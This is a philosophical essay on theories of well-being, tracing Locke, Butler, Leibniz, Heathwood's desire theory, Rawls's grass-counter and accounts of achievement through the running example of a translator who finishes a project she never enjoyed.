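Everyone wants happiness, but people live very differently, and Locke did not think this meant most of them were wrong. In section 55, a physician tells a patient who has sore eyes and likes wine that wine is good for him if he gets more pleasure from tasting it than from using his sight, and bad for him if he gets more from seeing. In section 56, Locke compares trying to please everyone with riches or glory to trying to satisfy everyone's hunger with cheese or lobsters, which some people find delicious and others disgusting. He thought the ancient philosophers had wasted their time arguing over whether the highest good was riches, bodily pleasure, virtue or contemplation, and that they might as well have argued over whether apples, plums or nuts taste best.

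Locke claims that different things are good for different people because people get pleasure from different things. He still assumes that things are good for people only through the pleasure they bring, whatever their tastes. His physician allows the patient to prefer wine to eyesight, but takes for granted that the patient should choose by comparing pleasures. His advice would not suit a patient who said, "I would enjoy the wine more, but I care more about being able to see."

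In section 60, Locke makes the separate claim that nobody can be wrong about a present pleasure, because a pleasure is exactly as great as it feels. If our actions had no consequences, he writes, we would always choose what was best for us. One can accept that tastes differ and still doubt that people are always right about their present pleasures. A person with unusual tastes might also misread her own feelings, perhaps because she is too busy to notice that she is miserable.

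Locke lists several ways people can be wrong about future pleasures. Distant pleasures look smaller than near ones, as distant objects do. Locke thinks nobody would ever touch wine if the headache and sick stomach came the moment he put down his glass, but a delay of a few hours is enough to make people discount them (section 65). People also overlook consequences, or persuade themselves that they will avoid them. And they underrate unfamiliar pleasures, partly because they have found things they once enjoyed insipid or nauseating on another occasion.

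So the man with sore eyes knows how much he likes the wine he is drinking, but he may be quite wrong about how much he would miss his sight. The physician's advice is sound only if the patient can compare the two, and he has not yet lost his sight.

Locke adds in section 71 that tastes can change. Someone who dislikes bread or tobacco may try it because he hears it is good for his health, and come to like it. Locke thought the same was true of virtue. Thinking about an action's purpose can make it somewhat more agreeable, as the thought of getting well helps a patient swallow a nasty medicine, but pleasure in the action itself comes mainly from practice. A person who has let bad habits form his tastes is therefore partly to blame for what he enjoys.

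Telling people to correct their tastes is consistent with holding that what is good for them depends on the tastes they have, since one set of tastes may bring a person much more pleasure over a lifetime than another. The drunkard would be better off if he could learn to enjoy sober evenings. But this gives no reason to think that everyone should acquire the same tastes, and Locke wanted some choices to be wrong for everyone.

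Locke relied on heaven to argue that eternal happiness is better for anyone than any earthly pleasure, whatever his tastes are now. In section 67 he allows that people may still have different tastes in heaven, but says that "the manna in heaven will suit every one’s palate", because God intends the place to make them happy. He adds in section 72 that a virtuous life would be the right choice even if it contained nothing but pain, as long as it might lead to eternal happiness. If there were no life after death, Locke writes, it would be right to conclude that we should eat, drink and enjoy what we like. A reader who does not expect an afterlife can keep the rest of his theory, but can then correct a person's choices only by appealing to her own pleasures over her lifetime.

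### The aim that becomes part of one's happiness

In section 57 Locke says that a person considering "a remote good as an end to be pursued" can suspend the choice until he has examined whether it would make him happy. Once he has chosen it, it becomes "a part of his happiness" and raises desire, and the uneasiness of that desire moves him to pursue it at every opportunity. This happens even if he chose too hastily and the thing will not make him happy, and false measures of good and evil have the same influence on his conduct as true ones.

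Locke's account explains well how someone can work for years at a thing he will not enjoy. Imagine a student who decides at eighteen that he will be happy as a barrister. He has hardly met one, but he now wants to be one, and every exam he has not yet passed makes him uneasy. He passes them all, joins a good set of chambers and is bored for the rest of his career. Locke writes in section 70 that when a man misses happiness, his great end, "he will acknowledge he judged not right", and the barrister may well do so.

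The translator does not, although she enjoyed her work no more than he enjoyed his.

Locke can explain why she wanted the translation for ten years, because her choice made it part of her happiness as she conceived it. But he would count the wanting differently from the plain desire theorist, who counted a desire of strength 50 as a gain of 50 when she fulfilled it. For Locke, to want the translation that much was to be that uneasy without it, so the desire made her worse off for as long as it lasted, on top of the tedium. Finishing brought her relief, and he counts relief from pain as a good, but she would never have had this discomfort if she had not chosen the aim.

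Locke might also have been surprised that the work never became pleasant, even after ten years of practice. He says in his preface that he enjoyed writing the *Essay*, and he compares the search for truth to hawking, in which the pursuit makes up much of the pleasure. He allows that practice makes things pleasant in most cases but not all, so the translator could be an exception. In that case her tastes did not suit her work, and by his account she would have done better to give it up.

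Being at peace with ten joyless years would not make her happy on Locke's account, because he holds that even the lowest degree of happiness includes some present pleasure. Locke does write in section 61, "For who is content is happy," but he is explaining there why people settle for small pleasures when they could have greater ones.

So Locke has to say that the translator judged wrongly, which is awkward given how he defines a wrong judgement. In section 64 he counts a judgement as wrong only if the person who made it must confess that it is, whatever others think of it. He had good reason to do so, because if tastes differ as much as the example of cheese and lobsters suggests, an outsider is in no position to tell someone that she has chosen badly. But the translator has been asked, with all the facts in front of her, and does not confess to any error. The usual causes of error are also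 missing, since she is not ignorant or in a hurry, and the work is no longer in the future, where it might look smaller than it is.

A follower of Locke could suspect the translator of deceiving herself, as people do when they cannot bear to think that they have wasted years. That is no doubt true of some people who talk as she does. But Locke's theory requires it to be true of all of them, and the theory is the only reason to think it is. Locke expects such people to admit that something went wrong because he takes it as certain that every intelligent being really seeks happiness, and that happiness consists in pleasure. Someone who sought pleasure and did not get it would admit this. If the translator honestly sees nothing to admit, the natural explanation is that she sought something other than pleasure.

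### Butler and Leibniz

Joseph Butler thought that most of the time people want something other than their own happiness. In the eleventh of his sermons he distinguishes self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular appetites and passions. Out of self-love we want things only as a means to happiness, while a particular appetite is for the thing itself. He uses this distinction to explain the paradox of hedonism. We enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone, he argues, because we already have an appetite for food.

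Butler was arguing against people who reduce all motives to self-love, but his argument also counts against Locke's claim in section 42 that happiness alone moves desire. One of Locke's own examples seems to fit Butler's view better. Section 39 mentions a man so eager for revenge that he can think of nothing else. He wants his enemy to suffer. He may expect to enjoy it, but he would probably be insulted by the offer of a drug that gave him the same enjoyment while his enemy prospered.

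Locke could reply that people want things as sources of pleasure, even when they are not thinking about the pleasure. This is hard to refute, since almost any desire can be redescribed that way, but he would need evidence for it. It is not enough that people are usually pleased to get what they want, because Butler's account predicts that too.

Butler's distinction explains why the translator sees no error, since she wanted a translation and has one. The distinction does not settle whether finishing was good for her, because a hedonist can accept everything Butler writes about motives and still count only her pleasure. Locke held that happiness is both the only thing that moves desire and the only thing that is good for us, so it was harder for him to say that she wanted the translation itself.

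Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected to a different part of the theory. His *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written in the early 1700s but not published until 1765, is a dialogue that follows Locke's book almost section by section. Leibniz wanted to keep the old principle that the will pursues the greatest good it is aware of. He thought the drunkard was only dimly aware of the greater good. In his view, we often reason about distant goods in words alone, as a parrot talks, with nothing vivid in mind. The drunkard can repeat that his health is worth more than wine, but the taste of wine is more vivid to him than the thought of his health.

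This is close to Locke's advice, since both men recommend making the distant good vivid by thinking about it. They disagree about the drunkard who admits that sobriety is better. Locke thinks he has made the right judgement and lacks only a matching desire, while Leibniz thinks he has barely made the judgement at all. The translator's case is harder to explain in Leibniz's way, because she has the finished book on her shelf and knows every line of it, so she is not just repeating words about a good she has never experienced.

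Leibniz also denied that desire is always painful. He thought that much of what drives us is urges too faint to notice, which we should not call pain because we are aware of pain. He considered this restlessness compatible with happiness and even necessary to it, since he believed that the happiness of created beings lies in continual progress towards greater goods. If he was right, the translator could have spent ten years wanting to finish her poem without the pain that Locke's theory attributes to desire. That would still leave the tedium of the work and the question of what she gained.

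## A disappointing cereal and a visit made from duty: two replies from desire theory

Locke held that a desire hurts as long as it is unsatisfied. Heathwood connects desire with feeling differently, holding that being pleased about something just is wanting it while believing that one has it. If he is right, anyone who still wants what she chose and knows she has it must be pleased about it, so no one like the translator could exist. In a later paper he gives desire theorists a different reply, which allows that the translator could exist but implies that the kind of wanting that kept her at her desk may do her no good.

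### The first bite

As a child, Heathwood loved Froot Loops, a breakfast cereal. As an adult he wanted some again, but when he ate them he hated them because they were much too sweet. Disappointments like this are the basis of an old objection to desire theories. Henry Sidgwick compared some satisfied desires to Dead Sea apples, fruits that look delicious and turn to ash in the mouth. If getting what you want is good for you, the cereal should have benefited Heathwood, but it doesn't seem to have.

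He answers that pleasure requires wanting something while believing that one is getting it. Before the first bite, he wanted the taste but did not have it. Once he had it, he stopped wanting it, and he took no second bite and wanted to spit out the first. So he never wanted the taste while believing that he was getting it. On his definition, a person is pleased that p, for its own sake, if and only if she wants p for its own sake and at the same time believes that p, where p is anything that might be so, such as that she is tasting Froot Loops.

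He requires belief rather than truth because people can take pleasure in things that have not happened. Al Gore, for example, was delighted for a time because he believed he had won an election that he had not won. Truth is also not enough, since good news gives no pleasure to someone who never hears it.

One might object that people enjoy things they never wanted. While Heathwood was working on the paper, his wife began to massage his shoulders. He had not been thinking about massages, but he enjoyed it very much. He replies that he began to want the sensations as soon as he noticed them. If she had asked whether to go on, he would have said yes at once.

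Flossing fails as a counterexample because the definition applies only to what a person wants for its own sake, and he wanted to floss only to have healthy teeth. It looks like a better one at first because he still wanted to floss while he was doing it, knew that he was doing it, and took no pleasure in it at any point.

All this would also be compatible with defining desire in terms of pleasure. Heathwood argues that pleasure cannot be the more basic of the two, because nobody can be pleased that something is so without believing that it is so. He thinks that if pleasure and belief were separate attitudes, nothing could explain why pleasure always comes with belief. If belief is part of pleasure, the connection needs no explanation, just as the fact that all bachelors are male needs none.

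### How two theories become one

Heathwood revises the desire theory in two ways. The first revision addresses a problem that led the American philosopher Richard Brandt, who had once defended a desire theory, to give up such theories. Suppose that all your life you have wanted rock and roll at your fiftieth birthday party. A week before the party, your taste changes permanently to easy listening. A theory that counts every desire you have ever had seems to imply that rock and roll would be better for you, because you wanted it for decades and have wanted easy listening for only a week. But playing rock and roll would force on you something you no longer want.

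Counting only what you want now does not solve the problem either. If you want to play pushpin today but will want poetry from tomorrow until you die, a permanent supply of pushpin would do you little good. To solve this, Heathwood counts a desire only when you have it and get its object at the same time. On this view, easy listening benefits you most at the party, and a lifetime of poetry benefits you more than a lifetime of pushpin.

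The second repair deals with Parfit's stranger, who recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. Heathwood adds up desires as the plain desire theory does, but goes by the person's beliefs instead of the facts. A desire adds its full strength to her well-being if she believes it has come true, subtracts the same amount if she believes it has not, and counts for nothing if she has no belief about it.

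A hedonist who thinks pleasure is an attitude might measure how well a life goes by adding up how pleased the person is about various things and subtracting how displeased she is about others. By Heathwood's definition, each of these pleasures is a desire that the person believes has come true. The desire theorist counts the same items and gives them the same values. Heathwood concludes that the two theorists hold the same theory in different words. He adds that reaching it by two independent routes is some reason to think it true.

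Many hedonists and desire theorists would reject the merger. A hedonist who thinks that pleasure is a feeling has no reason to accept it, and many desire theorists want to count desires toward well-being even when they are satisfied without the person's knowledge. Heathwood replies that these desire theorists can require the beliefs to be true, provided that hedonists add the same requirement.

Under this definition, the hedonist's totals for the translator are the same as the plain desire theorist's. The translator still wants the translation to exist, with a strength of 50, and she knows that it does. So she has a pleasure of 50, and her total is 50 − 10 = +40 rather than −10. In the life of cards, she would know that she had not translated the poem. That would be a displeasure of 50, making her total 30 − 50 = −20.

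The definition also applies to the years before she finished. Heathwood thinks it was good for you to look forward to rock and roll at your party, as long as you wanted it and expected to get it. By the same reasoning, as long as the translator wanted to finish the poem one day and believed that she would, she was pleased that she would. Heathwood therefore has to deny both that the ten years were joyless and that the translator felt nothing on reaching the last page.

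### The man who wants to be badly off

Richard Kraut's example of a guilty man seems to be another case of someone achieving an aim without pleasure. The man feels so bad about his past crimes that he wants to be badly off for its own sake. He takes a hard, boring and pointless job and is miserable in it. Because he has got what he wanted, desire theory seems to imply that he is doing well, which is absurd.

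Heathwood replies that nobody can be bored while getting everything he wants, because to be bored is to want to be doing something else. Finding work arduous, he argues, also involves having desires frustrated. So the man's days are full of frustrated desires, and the one desire they satisfy is his desire to be badly off. With invented numbers, the job might count as −60 and the satisfied desire as +20, which leaves him at −40.

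If the desire to be badly off had a strength of 80, however, his total would be −60 + 80 = +20. He would no longer be badly off, so his desire would be frustrated, and his total would fall to −60 − 80 = −140. But then he would be badly off, and the desire would be satisfied again. Heathwood says that the satisfaction must count for less than the frustrations, since otherwise the man would not have got what he wanted. In a note he accepts that this is a paradox and does not try to solve it. He thinks everyone, whatever their theory of well-being, faces a similar paradox about a person who wants his desires not to be satisfied.

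His account of boredom fits the translator well, since she could be bored with the afternoon's stanza while wanting to finish the poem. But the example of the guilty man does not show that she got any pleasure from what she wanted for its own sake.

### Still wanted, and not enjoyed

Heathwood no longer wanted the cereal, he wanted flossing only as a means, and the birthday guest had changed his mind. The translator, however, wanted the translation for its own sake, still wants it, and knows that she has it. William Lauinger calls this kind of case the overlap problem. In *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) agrees with him that people sometimes go on wanting the thing that is disappointing them, and thinks this is not particularly uncommon.

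Mariqueo-Russell also thinks the overlap requirement creates a problem of its own. Suppose you have wanted for years to climb a certain mountain, and you lose the desire moments before you reach the top. It is at least somewhat plausible that reaching the top still makes your life go better, but if only overlapping desires count, it does not.

Mariqueo-Russell explains disappointment by saying that people often want two things together. Lauinger's example is Dennis, who wants a job at a certain law firm, gets it and hates it. On Mariqueo-Russell's account, Dennis wanted to work there and enjoy it, so getting the job without the enjoyment neither satisfies his desire nor gives him half the benefit. Similarly, someone who wants salt with tequila, but doesn't want either alone, is no better off with only the salt.

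Many people who are disappointed in their careers are probably like Dennis, but the translator is not. She would choose the same ten years again knowing that she would not enjoy them, so enjoyment cannot have been part of what she wanted. She is also not disappointed, so her desire is not a Dead Sea apple in Mariqueo-Russell's sense, which requires that getting the object bring both disappointment and a lack of good feeling. Severe depression can stop people from enjoying things they want, but Mariqueo-Russell finds it plausible that they still benefit from getting them. On this view the translator could keep her full 50.

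Heathwood has to say instead that the translator's case is impossible. He points out that it is hard to describe anyone who wants something for its own sake, thinks he has it and does not enjoy it. He explains that a person who enjoys something must like it, that to like it is to be for it, and that to be for it is to want it. But even if everyone who enjoys something wants it, some people might still want what they have without enjoying it. The translator is certainly for her translation, since she would choose to make it again, but she says she gets no enjoyment from it.

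His argument about belief is also inconclusive, because it shows at most that belief is one ingredient of pleasure. A view on which the other ingredients are a desire and a feeling would explain equally well why nobody is pleased about something without believing it.

Philosophers who think that pleasure involves a feeling can accept the translator's report. In *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, Bramble (2013) holds that an experience is pleasant if and only if it contains a distinctive kind of feeling. The translator's experience may have lacked that feeling, however much she wanted what she had. In *Attitudinal and Phenomenological Theories of Pleasure*, Lin defends a mixture of the two approaches, on which pleasures depend on a person's favourable attitudes, but those attitudes must feel a certain way. On that view too, she could want the translation without taking pleasure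 in it, if her wanting did not feel that way.

Heathwood could reply that they mean pleasant experiences, whereas he means being pleased that something is so. But the translator is not pleased about her work in that sense either.

Pallies, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, argues that attitude theories face a problem whether or not the attitude that explains pleasure always comes with a feeling. If it does not, a person's pleasure can have very little to do with how anything feels to her. The translator, for example, would have a pleasure of 50 and feel nothing. If the attitude always comes with a feeling, attitude theorists lose their main objection to the rival view, which was that pleasures have no feeling in common. They could then say that the translator takes no pleasure in her book, but they would also have to say that she lacks the relevant attitude to it, even though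 she would choose to write it again.

Perhaps she enjoyed the work and did not notice. Bramble thinks people can have pleasures and pains of which they are entirely unaware at the time. He objects that an attitude theory cannot allow for them, because nobody can have an attitude to a sensation she is unaware of. For example, you might notice a background noise only when it stops, and then realise how obnoxious it was. Heathwood (2018), in *Unconscious Pleasures and Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure*, replies that people in such examples are unaware of their sensations only in a weak sense, and can still have attitudes to them. Bramble (2019), in *Unknown pleasures*, argues that this reply fails.

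Either of them could suggest that the translator had pleasures she overlooked, which is surely true of some real people. But to rule out a case like hers, Heathwood would need it to be true of everyone who seems to be like her. People notice the silence when a noise stops, but she has had years to look back on the work and has found no such pleasures.

### An afternoon that Gosling did not want

Heathwood's claim is more plausible about some kinds of wanting than about others. In *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* he borrows an example from Justin Gosling's 1969 book *Pleasure and Desire*. Gosling has been working indoors all morning and badly wants to go out and smell the country flowers. As he gets up, he gets a note from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on him for company. He looks longingly outside, then goes with a sinking heart to spend the afternoon cheering the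 man up. Gosling says afterwards that he did not want to visit the man at all.

A critic could object that Gosling must have wanted to visit his friend more than he wanted a walk, since nobody forced him to go. Heathwood thinks that Gosling and his critic are both right, because they use "want" in different senses. Parfit noticed the same ambiguity in the case of a friend who, without contradicting herself, wants the two of you to do what you want to do rather than what she wants to do.

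In the critic's sense, to want something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. Heathwood calls this behavioural desire. A person's strongest behavioural desire is for whatever she would choose first, her next strongest is for what she would choose if that were not available, and so on. This ranks her desires but does not obviously give them quantities, so it is not clear that they can be added up as the ledger requires.

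To want something, in Gosling's sense, is to find it appealing. Heathwood calls this genuine attraction, and it is stronger the more the thing appeals. Gosling chose the visit even though it didn't appeal to him at all and the walk appealed to him a great deal. Hume similarly distinguished calm passions from violent ones, and observed that a passion's influence on the will is not proportional to its violence.

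Kraut had considered this distinction when he discussed people who punish themselves. He accepted that such a man does not want his punishment in any ordinary sense, but thought that desire theorists could not appeal to this, since by "desire" they mean whatever we voluntarily seek. Heathwood's second reply is that they should give up this definition. In his revised theory, only genuine attraction counts towards well-being. He thinks this also fits Railton's requirement better, because Railton wrote of what a person would find compelling or attractive, and a mere disposition to act is neither.

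### Pizza, cigarettes and dinosaurs

Heathwood's main evidence is that the revised theory handles several difficult cases better. In one, you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You say you could not eat another thing and let your friend have it. You crave the slice all evening but never regret the choice. You gave up something for your friend, even though you got the outcome you most wanted in the behavioural sense and went on wanting that outcome.

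Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life can explain why turning a runaway trolley on to yourself to save five workers is a sacrifice, because by dying you lose all the desires you would have satisfied later. It can't explain why giving away a slice of pizza is a sacrifice, because you can still satisfy your later desires.

If only attraction counts, the explanation is simple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eating the slice appeals to you at a strength of 8 and your friend's eating it at 2. Giving it away then leaves you worse off by 6. If eating it would also have made you ashamed, at a strength of 7, you would have gained only 1 by eating it, so giving it away would have been better for you. Heathwood accepts that result. People who care warmly about a friend or an ideal do benefit when things go well for it, and he thinks Sidgwick and Brandt were mistaken to suggest excluding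 altruistic desires altogether.

A smoker who has resolved to quit spends a month craving cigarettes without smoking one. At every moment he gets what he would choose, so a theory that counts behavioural desires implies that he had a good month, though he would say it was dreadful. To rule out the reply that the month was good for him because he avoided cancer, Heathwood adds a version in which he dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm when it ends. He would then have been better off smoking, because cigarettes appealed to him all day and not smoking never did.

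In an example from a book by Fred Feldman, Lois is walking round a museum when she overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She thinks about it and wants not to be eaten by one. This is one of her strongest desires all day, measured by what she would choose or pay, and it is satisfied. But it would be odd if overhearing the remark had done her an enormous amount of good. She knows there is no danger, so she has no strong feeling about it, and on the revised theory she gains nothing.

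### Radios and injections

The American philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He could not see how this gave him even a weak reason to turn one on. Quinn was arguing about reasons for action, but Heathwood extends the point to well-being, because if turning on a radio were good for the man, he would have some reason to do it. The man has a behavioural desire to turn on radios but no attraction to doing so, so on the revised theory he does not benefit when the desire is satisfied.

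Parfit's addict, who has a painless craving every morning, may be just like him. Parfit does not say whether the injections appeal to the addict. If they do not, satisfying the desire for them does him no good. If they do, and the effects continue to appeal to him, Heathwood accepts that the drug is good for him, even if the addict wishes he did not want it. Heathwood argues that the word "addiction" is misleading because the drug does not damage the addict's health, work or relationships. Giving it to him would be more like introducing him to a new food or hobby.

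Parfit's own solution was to count only global desires. Heathwood worries that this brings back the problem of the trolley. Someone might think her life as a whole would be best if it ended in saving five people, and a global theory would then seem to imply that dying for them was best for her. If self-sacrifice is a problem for global theories, as the addict is for theories that add up all desires, then the appeal to attraction has the advantage that it can deal with both.

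Mariqueo-Russell accepts that the addict benefits somewhat when his desires for the drug are satisfied. But most people would not want to depend on a drug that gave them no enjoyment, and if the addict wants to be free of it, that desire is frustrated every day. Mariqueo-Russell adds that intuitions about such extreme cases are less reliable than intuitions about real addicts, whose addictions frustrate more of their desires than they satisfy.

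The distinction between the two senses of desire changes how Heathwood treats flossing. In his earlier paper, he set it aside because he wanted it only as a means, but he now doubts that this is the right test. A father who longs to see top grades on his son's school report may want them only for what they lead to, but it still seems good for the father when they arrive. The difference that matters may be that the grades appeal to the father, while flossing does not appeal to Heathwood.

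### Another look at the ledger

Suppose that the translation never appealed to the translator. She chose it because she thought the poem deserved to be read, and went on choosing it every year. In the behavioural sense she wanted it very much, but on the revised theory that desire contributes nothing, either when she satisfies it or when she plays cards instead. The tedium and the card evenings still count, because she was really averse to the one and would really have enjoyed the other. Heathwood's two replies therefore add these rows to the ledger:

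| Account | Ten years of translating | Ten years of cards |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure is wanting something and believing one has it | 50 − 10 = +40 | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| Only genuine attraction counts, and the aim had no appeal | 0 − 10 = −10 | 30 − 0 = +30 |

The figures in the second row are the same as the hedonist's were originally.

If the aim appealed to her with strength $a$, she would score $a - 10$ for translating and $30 - a$ for playing cards, so translating would score higher once $a$ was above 20. But Heathwood believes, though his argument does not depend on it, that someone who is genuinely attracted to a thing and believes she has it takes pleasure in it. So if the translation appealed to her with strength 50 when she finished, she took pleasure of strength 50 in having finished it. On that view, the revised desire theory and hedonism still give the same total at every value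 of $a$, as long as she knows what she has got.

She might also have had no enthusiasm for the translation but dreaded leaving the poem untranslated. If that dread counted for −45 in the life of cards, that life would score 30 − 45 = −15, slightly worse than the −10 for translating. Many conscientious people are like this. They get little joy from keeping a promise but would feel terrible about breaking it. A hedonist agrees that keeping it is better for them, because feeling terrible is unpleasant.

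The revision has a serious drawback. Desire theories were attractive partly because their defenders did not have to overrule people who care more about other things than about pleasure. In his earlier paper, Heathwood called it arrogant and paternalistic of a hedonist to overrule such people. But a defender of the revised theory must do exactly the same to someone who values achievement from conviction but feels no enthusiasm for it.

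Heathwood can say that the translator is like the person who gave away the pizza. Both acted on a belief about what was worth doing, and both got something that did not appeal to them. But he would agree that he had made a small sacrifice. The smoker would agree that his month was bad, and Lois would not claim to have gained anything. These cases are persuasive partly because the people in them would accept what the theory implies about them, and the translator might not.

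One could try to exclude only those desires whose satisfaction the person herself does not regard as good for her. That would deal with the pizza and probably the radios, and the translator would keep her 50 if she thought finishing had been good for her. But a desire theorist is trying to explain what it is for something to be good for a person, and this version uses the idea of being good for a person in the explanation. The person might also be wrong about what is good for her, as Locke thought people often were.

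### The joyless chess player

To address the worry that his theory excludes too much, Heathwood imagines a being that has only behavioural desires. It is very good at chess, aims to win, and does. Many people first think that winning must be good for it. He suspects that they are imagining someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who is less unemotional than his reputation suggests and even cries. The chess player is more like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Winning does not appeal to it and losing would not bother it. Heathwood thinks that once we picture it properly, we will see that it gains nothing by winning, except perhaps in the metaphorical sense in which an oil change is good for a car.

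Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply desire theories to existing AI agents built on language models. One such agent, a character in a simulated town, is given the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and invites all the residents. They argue that such an agent has desires on most accounts of desire, and that its life can therefore go well or badly if a desire theory is true. To meet Heathwood's restriction, they suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it chooses the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, rather than from compulsion or habit. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) replies that the leading versions of the main theories of well-being do not imply that such agents have well-being. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, argues that an AI system would need to be sentient to have welfare.

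By finding something appealing, Heathwood meant more than reasoning towards one's goals. If such reasoning were enough for genuine attraction, the chess player would have it, since it works out its moves in order to win. The translator would have it too, and her 50 would count again. We also couldn't explain why Gosling's visit was a sacrifice, because he reasoned his way to it as well.

The chess player is weaker evidence about the translator than it may seem. Like her, it feels no enthusiasm for its goal. But Heathwood also describes it as in no way invested in its goals, and nothing in the description suggests that it thinks winning is worthwhile. The translator thinks the poem was worth ten years of her life and can explain why. Someone who finds it obvious that the chess player gains nothing may be responding to its lack of any such conviction rather than to the lack of enthusiasm it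 shares with her.

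## The man who counts blades of grass: does the worth of the aim matter?

Many people would agree with the translator that her poem has worth. Someone else could be just as convinced of the worth of an aim that nobody else sees any point in. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems.

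### What Rawls concluded

Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life that is best for him. Adapting an idea of Sidgwick's, he holds that this is the plan the person would choose if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned without error and properly imagined what it would be like to carry out each plan. The things with a major place in that plan are good for him. Rawls also thinks that people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex, so someone who can play both chess and draughts will usually prefer chess. He calls this the Aristotelian Principle and uses it to explain why rational plans tend to include the things people commonly think valuable.

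The grass-counter is an exception, since he can do hard mathematics but enjoys only counting. Rawls admits that we would be surprised to meet him and would look for some other explanation. Perhaps he acquired an aversion to company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. But if the man really cannot enjoy anything else, and nothing can be done to change him, Rawls concludes that counting is good for him. Rawls uses the case only to show that his definition of a person's good would still work if the Aristotelian Principle turned out to be false.

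This conclusion is easier to accept because the man enjoys counting, so a hedonist would agree with it. Even Hooker, who thinks that fulfilling a desire to count grass is no benefit in itself, accepts that any pleasure the man gets from it is a benefit. To see whether the worth of an aim matters, we have to consider a case in which he gets no pleasure from counting.

### A counter who gets no pleasure from it

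Suppose that a different man decides, after months of thought, to spend ten years counting the grass in every lawn in his city. He finds it as tedious as the translator found her work. He arrives at the right total, feels nothing, and would do it again. He too could have spent the time playing cards with friends, and would have enjoyed it. With the same invented numbers as before, and a value of 0 for the total, the ledger looks like this:

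| Account | Translating | Counting grass | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | −10 | −10 | +30 |
| Plain desire theory | 50 − 10 = +40 | 50 − 10 = +40 | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| Objective list | 45 − 10 = +35 | 0 − 10 = −10 | +30 |

Only the objective-list theorist distinguishes between the two projects. He can defend this with Hooker's method of comparing lives that are as alike as possible. In one life, the translator's work is good, and in the other it is worthless because she unknowingly used a corrupt text. Similarly, the counter's total is right in one life and wrong in the other, because he missed a lawn without noticing. Each person has the same feelings and beliefs in both lives. Many people will think the translator is better off if her translation is good, but hardly anyone will think the counter is worse off for missing a lawn. By the plain desire theory's formula, however, the missed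 lawn lowers his well-being by 100, because a desire of strength 50 goes from fulfilled to frustrated.

The two people reflected for equally long, worked equally hard and wanted equally to succeed. If we are right to judge their cases differently, it seems to be because a good translation is worth producing and a count of blades of grass is not.

Hooker uses another test to decide whether living a morally good life belongs on his list. He asks whether we feel sympathy for people who lack the thing. We would feel sorry for the translator if her only manuscript burned, but it is hard to feel sorry for the counter about his missing lawn. Hooker warns that a lack of sympathy can have other causes, such as a belief that the person deserves to do badly. Here, we might lack sympathy because we cannot imagine caring about the total. A desire theorist will say that we are failing to take into account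 how much the counter cares about it.

### Difficulty and competence

The list theorist still has to explain what makes an achievement valuable. In sport, the value doesn't seem to come from what the achievement produces. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, a blog post about her book *Achievement*, points out that being on top of Everest has no value in itself. Climbing there is still a great achievement, though getting there by helicopter hardly counts as one.

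Bradford's explanation is that climbing is difficult. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, because he finds it hard, but not for most people. The person must also bring about the result competently, since someone with a hopelessly confused idea of what he is doing may struggle and succeed by accident. In her view, achievements are good because they exercise characteristically human capacities. Doing something difficult exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason.

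Difficulty here means effort rather than complexity. *Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein, 2016) reports two of her examples. A conversation in one's native language is complex but easy, while holding a heavy rock over one's head is simple but hard. Competence roughly means having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions lead to the result.

The counter passes the test of competence, because he knows how his method produces the total, but he might fail the test of difficulty. Bradford counts only effort above a certain intensity, so a very long, easy task does not count as harder than an hour of intense exertion. This would exclude a man who strolls round the park counting as he goes, but not one who has to concentrate as hard as he can because he must start a lawn again whenever he loses his place. If he tries as hard as the translator, his achievement has as much of what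 Bradford calls essential value as the translator's, because that value does not depend on what an achievement produces.

Bradford discusses the similar example of washing all your clothes by hand with a washboard. She accepts that this is an achievement but says that we usually shouldn't pursue it because we have better ones to pursue. She adds that people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, which suggests that they think difficult things are worth doing for their own sake. But most people who bake bread enjoy it, so a hobby that people kept up without enjoying it would be better evidence.

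She also allows that a valuable product makes an achievement more valuable overall. Suppose effort and competence account for 20 of the translator's 45, and the quality of the translation for the other 25. The counter would then get only the 20, which leaves him at 20 − 10 = +10. He would still have done better to play cards, but his success would have done him some good.

Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, thinks that the product should matter more than it does on Bradford's account. Hirji borrows from Virginia Woolf the example of William and Judith, equally talented siblings in Elizabethan England. William has an education and free time and writes masterpieces, while Judith has housework and a forced marriage and writes mediocre sonnets. If Judith struggles more, Bradford's account implies that her achievement has more essential value than William's, and more than the much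 better poems she would have written in an easier life. Hirji finds this hard to believe and proposes that some capacities, such as creative ones, are fully exercised only when the result is good. The translator's gift for language is probably one of them. Hirji still counts the will among the capacities that matter, however, so a counter who pushed his will to its limit would have achieved something.

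In a lecture, the University of Toronto philosopher Thomas Hurka (2024) measures the significance of a goal partly by its extent, meaning how many times, places, objects and especially people it includes. The translator's goal connects her to a poet before her and to readers after her, while counting the grass in one lawn has very little extent. But extent is a poor way to exclude pointless goals, because the counter can always add more lawns.

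When Hurka once applied for a post at Harvard, an interviewer asked him whether it was intrinsically good to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island. He now holds that trivial knowledge and trivial achievements have minimal value, but that pursuing them is nearly always a mistake because it keeps us from something better. He objects to setting a threshold below which achievements are worth nothing, because many achievements just below it would then be worth less than a single one just above it.

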